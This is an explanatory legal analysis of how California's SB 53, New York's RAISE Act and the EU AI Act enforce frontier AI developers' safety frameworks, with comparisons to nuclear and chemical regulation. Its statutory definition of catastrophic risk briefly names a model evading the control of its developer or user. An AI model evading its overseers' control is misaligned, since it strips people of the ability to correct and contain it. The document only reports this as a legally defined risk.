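# Enforcing AI safety rules against developers: fines, lawsuits and the legal force of voluntary policies in California, New York and the EU

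## What the three laws require and who enforces them

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence models to manage, and partly disclose, the risk that those models contribute to mass harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is much broader, with rules on deepfakes, chatbots and banned practices, but one part governs the makers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that part since 2 August 2026.

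California and New York took the safety framework from existing industry practice and made it a legal requirement backed by penalties. In this document, a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislators copied the finding almost word for word.

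Enforcement has started quickly. California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 16 November 2026, and the Commission has had inquiries under way since August. These first cases raise the question of whether an authority can hold a developer to a policy that no law required it to write, and the statutes only partly settle it.

### Coverage

The two American laws use the same two tests, one for the model and one for the company behind it. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, each a single arithmetic calculation on a computer chip. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Because the count also includes computing power that a company intends to use, a company can be covered before its model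 exists.

A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties, and all of the penalties discussed below, fall on this group. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory inside a rich corporate group still qualifies. Revenue is the easier of the two tests for an outsider to check, since only the developer knows exactly how many computing operations it used in training. The California Legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

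New York's amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges. California's SB 53 has no territorial limit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, thinks it may therefore reach developers based elsewhere.

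The AI Act has no revenue test. It places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models "with systemic risk", its class for the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in that class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

### What counts as catastrophic

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following in that incident:

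- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The casualties must come from one incident, so a hundred deaths spread over a hundred separate conversations with a chatbot would not meet the definition. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model caused together with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

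The European Commission's list of risks, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), includes weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, which all have counterparts in the two state laws. It also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which have no counterpart in either.

### The duties

A large frontier developer must first write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks from models the company uses only in-house. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change,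 it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Neither state fixes how safe a model has to be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and instead requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage the risk. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether a developer followed the framework it wrote, and a thin framework is easier to follow than an ambitious one. The two laws describe these frameworks in slightly different words, though Morrison Foerster treats the frameworks as identical. California requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A lawyer arguing that a vague framework is no framework at all would therefore have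 a slightly stronger case in New York.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller frontier developer's report gives basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can include all this in the "system card" that developers commonly publish with a model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

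Some information goes only to the state. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which are narrowly defined, within 15 days of discovery in California. In New York, they must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

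Both laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they are following their frameworks. Both laws excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban extends beyond the documents that the statutes require, so a blog post or an interview could in principle breach it.

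Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees in safety-risk roles who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the employer's action, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

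Of the three laws, only New York's requires registration. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts, and pay its share of the cost of administering the law.

In the EU, all providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for authorities and for the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most of the detail on how to meet these duties is in the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025.

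### The enforcers

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries on internal use. It can share incident reports with other state bodies and the federal government, but it cannot fine anyone. These filings are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 an annual public report will give anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

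In New York, the Attorney General brings the cases that carry the large penalties. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead them, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) handles day-to-day supervision. It sits within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Unlike California's emergency office, DIGIT can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, and can fine a developer $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for failing to register.

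The governor named DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, the local radio station WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The registration portal has since opened, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new evaluation centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that does not register.

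In the EU, the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, with support from a panel of 60 independent experts. The office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with model providers, and another for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report its provider. National authorities police most other AI systems under the Act but do not take the lead on general-purpose models.

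| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Start | Can private parties sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report incidents; make no false statements; protect whistleblowers | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | Not for the Act's penalties; covered employees can sue over retaliation |
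| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California, but with registration and without whistleblower protection | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration and supervision | 1 January 2027 | No |
| AI Act (EU), general-purpose models | Document the model; adopt a copyright policy; summarise training content; with systemic risk, also assess and reduce it | European Commission, through the AI Office | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Reports go to the AI Office, which decides whether to act |

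The main penalty clauses in the California and New York laws apply only to large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must still report incidents and avoid false statements, but it faces no fine under either clause if it does not. Both laws also add to duties under other statutes and do not limit any existing right or remedy. Claims therefore remain possible under consumer-protection or nuisance law, including claims about promises that neither statute required.

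### How the penalties came down

California's first attempt was stricter. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have created a state Board of Frontier Models with power to issue guidance and set auditing standards, and would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's SB 53 drew on that report and was limited to transparency requirements.

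The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the concessions to opponents. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, and developers would file risk assessments for internal models confidentially instead of disclosing them publicly. The bill also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Illinois has since adopted SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027 and includes independent compliance audits.

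New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's revenue test, set the start date at 1 January 2027 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

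## Which published policies are legally binding

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports, blog posts and pledges made at international summits. Anthropic's transparency hub (2026) lists several voluntary commitments, including the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the AI summit in Seoul. California and New York penalise a company for breaking its own policy only if that policy is a "frontier AI framework", the document that each state requires a large frontier developer to write. It is therefore easy to tell which policies are binding unless a company publishes two documents that both look like frameworks, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do.

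### California's own-framework rule

The California Legislature gave the Attorney General four grounds for seeking a penalty. Three concern disclosure: failing to publish or file a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement, and failing to report an incident. The fourth applies when a large frontier developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

This makes the company's own text the legal standard. The state has to show that the company did not do something its framework called for, which raises its own problems of proof, but it does not have to show that anyone was hurt or that the company fell below an outside measure of safety. The severity of the breach affects only the size of the penalty. A developer could therefore break the law by skipping a demanding test it had set for itself, while a rival with weaker safeguards and a looser framework complied.

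### Changing a framework

A developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It does not have to give advance notice or get approval, and the new version can be weaker than the old one. The state does not have to find the justification persuasive, although a false one could breach the ban on misleading statements. A developer can therefore usually avoid breaking a promise by removing it from the framework before acting against it.

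Nothing in the Act excuses a breach of an earlier version, so an investigator needs the text that applied on the day in question. The 30-day window for publishing changes can make that text hard to identify. Suppose a developer adopts a new version on 1 March, acts on it the next day and publishes it on 30 March. The Act does not specify which version governed the developer's conduct before publication. The developer would argue that the window has little purpose if an unpublished change has no effect. The state would answer that a developer must publish the same framework that it complies with. The state's reading looks stronger, because the developer's would let a company defend itself with an amendment that nobody outside the company had seen.

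A company can also bind itself to a procedure for making changes. SB 53 requires every framework to describe how the developer reviews and updates it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53, OpenAI promises to present material updates to the safety committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. If OpenAI rewrote the framework without doing so, California could treat the omission as a breach, even if the new text met every requirement of the Act.

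### New York

From 1 January 2027, New York can penalize a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This rule is in section 1427 of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and uses the same words as California's. Morrison Foerster includes it in its summary of the amended RAISE Act, but some other summaries leave it out. In December 2025, the New York Law Journal (2025) reported that the Attorney General could sue large developers that failed to report as required or made false statements. It may have omitted the framework rule because legislators didn't introduce the amending bill until January 2026.

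New York's revision rules match California's, including the 30-day deadline. DIGIT can also write rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks. That could make it easier to tell which published policies are binding, because each company would have to put on record which document it regards as its framework. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks on their websites but not to file them.

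### The EU's Code of Practice

In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

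Signing the Code therefore changes how a company shows compliance but does not change its legal duties. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for infringing the Act or for failures during an investigation, such as ignoring a demand for documents. It does not list departing from the Code as a ground for a fine, but it requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

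A signatory still takes a risk by ignoring part of the Code. It loses the easy way of showing compliance on that point, and if it cannot show that it met its duties under Article 55 some other way, the Commission can use the departure as evidence that it broke the Act. During a formal dialogue with the Commission under Article 93, a provider may also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make them binding by decision.

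The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, were not on the list either. Developers that did not sign must still comply with the Act.

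OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's statutory framework in California, while in the EU it is the public summary of a fuller safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code. If OpenAI failed to follow a paragraph on cyberattacks, California could seek a penalty for that failure alone, but the Commission would have to connect it to a duty in the AI Act. Some paragraphs may not be binding in either place. The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. Because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, the Attorney General would have trouble penalising a failure to follow that part.

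### Companies with two documents

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that its new Frontier Compliance Framework "will serve as our compliance framework for SB 53", while its Responsible Scaling Policy, published since 2023 to explain how it manages extreme risks, "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

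OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI wrote in it that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of SB 53, and designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". The company's older Preparedness Framework remains in use. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

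| Document | How the company describes it | Does SB 53 make it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Its compliance framework for SB 53 | Yes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Its voluntary safety policy | Unsettled |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Its "Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53 | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The foundation of its approach, including practices beyond legal requirements | Unsettled |

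Many other developers have safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have them, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. If a large frontier developer has only one such document, either that document is the framework the law requires or the developer has failed to publish one.

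SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so neither the labels Anthropic and OpenAI give their policies nor the companies' own choice settles which ones qualify. Anthropic's older policy appears to fit the definition. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, sets capability thresholds, describes planned safeguards, makes a named officer responsible for carrying out the policy and specifies who must approve each risk report. In its findings, the Legislature also used the phrase "frontier AI frameworks" for the policies that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, and Anthropic's was one of the best known. Courts must construe the Act liberally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself says that it "may serve some regulatory requirements".

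The opposing argument is that only the framework required by SB 53 is enforceable. Under the Act, a large developer must write and comply with "a" framework that covers all ten required topics. One complete document satisfies that duty, and the penalty clause's phrase "own frontier AI framework" most naturally refers to that document. Anthropic also says in a footnote to its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for dangers such as existential threats, and deals with SB 53's definition elsewhere. This is weaker support than it appears, because a disaster on that scale would also pass the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. A better argument is that if every additional safety document became enforceable, companies would have a reason to stop writing them, and the Legislature expressly encouraged developers to disclose more than the minimum in their transparency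 reports.

A court would probably treat only the designated document as the framework, at least if that document is complete. The state would have a stronger case if the designated document contained nothing useful on a required topic and the company's real protocol was in the other document. The company would then have to accept that the other document filled the gap or admit that it had published an incomplete framework, which is also a ground for a penalty.

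OpenAI is more exposed to this argument than Anthropic. OpenAI writes in its designated framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. Internal governance is one of the ten topics. The Attorney General could argue that the reference makes the appendix part of the binding text, and OpenAI could answer that pointing readers to further detail is not a promise to follow it.

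In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, treated OpenAI's older safety framework as binding when it claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the group believed that the model had reached OpenAI's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself that the framework required at that level. OpenAI did not publish its *Frontier Governance Framework* until almost five months after the Act took effect. If OpenAI had designated no other document by February, it would have struggled to argue that the older framework was voluntary, because that would have meant it had no published framework at all.

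A developer can still be liable over a policy outside its statutory framework, under SB 53's ban on misleading statements or under other laws. California's suit against OpenAI includes claims of public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on which document OpenAI chose as its framework.

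### The incentive to promise less

A company that writes its own framework and can be penalised for breaking it has a reason to remove promises or make them vague, because vague promises are harder to enforce. Neither California nor New York sets a minimum safety standard that would stop frameworks from getting steadily weaker, and neither rewards a company for making stricter commitments.

OpenAI's designated framework contains some of the drafting one would expect if this argument is right. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors. OpenAI says that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which is almost impossible to breach. The framework divides cyber capabilities into three tiers but specifies no particular safeguard for any of them, and OpenAI undertakes only to apply "appropriate" mitigations. A complaint like the Midas Project's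 would be much harder to support under this text.

OpenAI's framework contains firmer commitments. OpenAI commits to assessing the framework at least every 12 months and to deciding every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough further safeguards. That comes close to a pledge to hold back a dangerous model, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It also calls its decision on whether a model has reached a danger threshold a "holistic judgment", so a court would have little to measure the decision against.

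None of this proves that the threat of a penalty caused the vagueness. Developers also hedge because tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable and change quickly, and a document written for both California and the EU will tend to use general language. A better way to check would be to compare the same promise in a company's documents from before and after the law took effect.

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to such a test and complicates the argument. Version 2.0, issued in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so the company would have to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge.

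Anthropic blamed competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their overall level of protection. A revision in April 2026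 clarified that Anthropic might also consider pausing in other circumstances, but did not commit it to doing so.

By Anthropic's account, this policy was always voluntary, so SB 53 imposed no penalty for breaking the old pledge. The company withdrew the pledge anyway. Its stated reasons do not mention legal risk, and competition alone would explain the change. Legal risk could still have played a part, because Anthropic could not be certain a court would agree that the policy was voluntary, and the revision came only eight weeks after the Act took effect.

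Even if the pledge had been in Anthropic's designated framework, SB 53 would not have stopped the company from removing it. Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published a new text and an explanation anyway. The law would have made a difference only while the pledge was in force, when training or releasing a model without adequate safeguards could have led to a penalty.

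Anthropic replied to the worry about weaker promises when it published its compliance framework, writing that SB 53 ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models become more capable or competition intensifies. The rule does make any retreat public, so employees, customers and legislators can object, but it does not prevent one. Anthropic had also endorsed the bill with its penalties included. Among the requirements that would formalise what it and many other developers already did, Anthropic listed having to keep framework commitments or face a fine.

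The ten compulsory topics also offer some protection, because a company cannot leave out a subject it finds awkward. An empty answer on one of them may mean that the framework is not a "compliant document", which should be easier to argue in New York because the state demands detail. Keeping a second, voluntary document may also help, because a company can then publish goals it might miss without turning each miss into a violation. Anthropic's policy now includes a "roadmap" of goals that the company explicitly does not treat as hard commitments, though it promises to grade itself against them in public. The drawback is that the state will find the more ambitious document harder to enforce.

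On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors with President Donald Trump at the White House. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so no authority can penalise a signatory simply for breaking it. Its pledge on auditors deals with the same subject as the compulsory independent audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

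A signatory that is also a large frontier developer could make that pledge enforceable by writing it into its designated framework. Skipping the audit would then breach SB 53 for as long as the pledge stayed in the framework. The accord does not require any company to do this.

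## How other regulators treat rules that companies write for themselves

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) proposed that governments make each company write safety rules suited to its own risks. A government agency would approve the rules or send them back for revision, and the law would punish any breach. Ayres and Braithwaite expanded the proposal in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, described a broader category of laws that require firms to plan for a public goal but let them decide how to reach it. California's SB 53 follows most of Braithwaite's design, but the state does not approve the companies' rules.

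### What approval adds

Braithwaite wanted legislators to set minimum standards and the agency to reject any company rules that fell below them. Citizens' groups could comment on the rules before the agency approved them. Each company would have an internal compliance group, and it would be a crime for the group's director not to tell the agency when managers overruled the group.

Braithwaite expected companies to write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and he conceded he had no fully satisfactory answer. One partial remedy was to punish a company more severely for having no rules than for breaking them. California does not do this, since it applies the same $1 million cap to both violations.

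Other American laws also let companies write their own plans without government approval, but they usually require another check. In the early 1980s, companies that stored oil had to write plans for preventing spills and faced civil penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed a plan only after a spill, but a professional engineer had to certify it first. Meat processors write their own food-safety plans without prior approval, but federal inspectors are continuously present in their plants. SB 53 requires neither certification by an outside professional nor regular inspections, so a weak framework could stay in use for a long time before any official examined it closely.

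Approval does not guarantee a good plan either. American coal mines submit their roof-support plans to a federal agency for approval, and one mining official told Braithwaite that weak plans could explain the country's last four major disasters. Approval does make a plan easier to enforce, because the company cannot easily claim that the text was only an aspiration. In 1981, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for not following an approved plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had approved.

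Coglianese and Lazer concluded that this kind of regulation works best where officials cannot easily measure the harm they want to prevent and where firms or their technology differ too much for one technical rule. Frontier AI fits both conditions. Their model also helps to explain why a law should require planning as well as punish broken plans. A firm will plan voluntarily if it expects the net benefit of carrying out the plan to exceed the cost of planning. Once it has planned, it knows the actual net benefit and will carry out the plan voluntarily only if that benefit is positive.

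Suppose a developer studies a new model and finds a danger that would take six months to fix. The delay might benefit the public but lose the developer money, making M negative. A penalty for ignoring the plan could push the developer to act. But if that were the only penalty, it would also lower E(M), because the developer would know beforehand that its research might force an expensive delay. It would then have a reason to do less research or hide the results. The law therefore needs a second penalty, for inadequate planning, and officials who can recognise when planning is inadequate.

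SB 53 penalises developers that have no safety framework or violate the one they have, but it barely specifies how thorough their planning must be. Massachusetts took the opposite approach with toxic chemicals, requiring companies to plan reductions but not to carry them out. In one survey cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80 per cent of facilities still carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Many of those projects probably saved money, so the result is weak evidence that AI developers would voluntarily adopt safeguards that delay a profitable product.

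The sectors below all rely on rules that companies write, at least in part. They differ in how closely officials check them.

| Sector | What the company writes | What gives it legal force | Official checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Operating procedures and commitments | Licences and federal rules; commitments alone have none | Licensing and inspections |
| Hazardous chemicals | Hazard analyses and operating procedures | A federal rule requiring companies to carry them out | Inspections |
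| Drug studies after approval | Study designs and timetables | A requirement from the drug regulator; commitments alone have less force | Review of plans and progress reports |
| Investment advice | Compliance policies | A federal rule requiring advisers to implement them | Examinations |
| Financial cybersecurity in New York | Security policies | A state regulation | Examinations and an annual certificate |
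| Frontier AI in California | Safety framework | SB 53 | No approval or routine inspection |

### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, separates legal obligations from "regulatory commitments". Obligations come from regulations, orders and licences, and a plant's owner generally cannot change them without the NRC's approval. A commitment is a written statement of a specific action that the owner has agreed or volunteered to take. In guidance for its staff, the NRC (2013) said that owners are not "legally bound" to fulfil commitments, but it expects them to do so in good faith. Owners can change or drop commitments through their own procedures and report some of those changes to the NRC.

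NRC staff may not rely on a voluntary commitment when they decide that a proposed change to a plant is safe. If the decision depends on the commitment, they must turn it into an obligation, for example by adding it to the licence, or put it in one of the formal safety documents that the NRC's rules control. California and New York do not approve AI models before release, so their officials do not have to decide at that stage whether a voluntary commitment is important enough to make binding.

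The formal safety documents are a middle category. The NRC sets rules for what they contain, how owners may change them and how owners report those changes. A framework under SB 53 is more like these documents than like a commitment, because the Act prescribes its topics and requires the developer to publish material changes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is closer to a commitment, judging by the company's description of it as voluntary.

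The evidence on whether nuclear plant owners keep non-binding promises is mixed. The NRC (1998) audited eight plants and found only minor, isolated failures to carry out commitments. The agency now audits a sample of commitments at each plant every three years, and its guidance allows about 60 hours per audit, including travel. In the 2011 *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments*, the NRC's Inspector General found that staff did not all understand the term "commitment" the same way, and that they may have accepted commitments where a binding requirement was needed for safety.

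The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how much the legal category can matter. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Doesn’t Know the Meaning of Commitment*, an article by an advocacy group critical of the agency, the plant's owner promised the NRC in 1988 and again in 1999 to run a programme to control corrosion from boric acid, a chemical in the reactor's cooling water. In early 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had severely damaged the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) set out a fine of $5.45 million, the largest the agency had ever proposed:

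- $5 million for running the reactor with a leak that its technical specifications, which are part of the licence, prohibited;
- $110,000 for not fully following the company's own corrosion procedure;
- $110,000 for restarting the plant without finding and correcting the cause of the acid deposits;
- $230,000 for inaccurate records and inaccurate answers to the NRC.

The company's own procedure was enforceable because federal quality rules require nuclear plants to follow their written procedures when they carry out safety-related work. SB 53 gives legal force to a developer's framework in much the same way. But the breach of the procedure accounted for only about 2 per cent of the fine, even though the NRC considered it wilful and imposed the maximum penalty for a single violation. Almost all the rest was for breaching a condition that the company could not change on its own.

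The owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, paid without challenging the penalty. In its reply, it accepted responsibility for its past performance but declined to address the allegation that it had acted wilfully. In January 2006 it agreed to pay another $28 million, about five times the whole civil penalty, to avoid criminal prosecution for lying to the government, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

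The NRC can also criticise a plant without alleging a violation. According to the agency's description of its oversight process, inspectors may record a formal finding when an owner fails to meet a standard it set for itself, even if no law required that standard. SB 53 creates no equivalent for a developer's voluntary policies.

A company's promise can become binding even if it goes beyond what the regulator expects. Companies applying to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for licences to use radioactive materials sometimes promise stricter precautions than the agency's guides recommend. Under the NRC's *Enforcement of License Conditions in Material Licenses*, inspectors enforce such a promise once it is in the licence, unless following it would be unsafe. A company must apply for a licence amendment to relax the promise, whereas an AI developer can relax its own framework without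 anyone's permission.

A federal appeals court took a similar view in a 1979 case against the carmaker Chrysler. Chrysler had described its vehicles' parts and settings in applications to the EPA, which issued certificates allowing it to sell the vehicles. It then departed from some of those specifications. The court upheld the penalties despite Chrysler's argument that its cars still met federal emission limits. An AI developer that skipped a promised test could expect a court to reject the defense that its model had turned out to be safe.

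Nuclear regulation differs from AI regulation mainly in supervision. A reactor cannot operate without a licence, and the NRC wrote that it would have shut Davis-Besse down immediately if it had known about the leak. The NRC also enforces its rules regularly. It took 71 of its more serious "escalated" actions against companies and individuals in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). In its enforcement policy, the NRC (2025) presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the agency's requirements. No regulator could presume the same of an AI developer that merely complies with a framework whose level of safety the developer chose.

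### Hazardous chemicals

American regulators looked for new ways to prevent chemical accidents after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In 1992, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule for sites that hold more than a specified amount of certain dangerous chemicals.

The company must analyse each process that uses those chemicals, identify what could go wrong and write operating procedures for normal conditions and emergencies. It must certify the procedures every year and audit its compliance every three years. The company writes the procedures itself, but OSHA's rule requires it to carry them out. The EPA has a parallel rule to protect people outside the site, and environmental inspectors can arrive unannounced to check whether a company has followed its own plan.

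OSHA's best-known case under these rules followed the March 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City. BP signed a formal settlement in which it agreed to pay more than $21 million and correct the hazards that OSHA had identified. OSHA later concluded that BP had left many of them uncorrected, and in August 2010 BP agreed to pay a further $50.6 million for failing to do the work it had promised. BP could have refused to sign the settlement, but once it had signed, OSHA could enforce it.

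Settlements of this kind may matter more for AI than the original frameworks. A developer accused of breaking a vague promise might agree to specific tests, deadlines and outside checks to end the case. The authority would then have much clearer terms to enforce if the company failed again.

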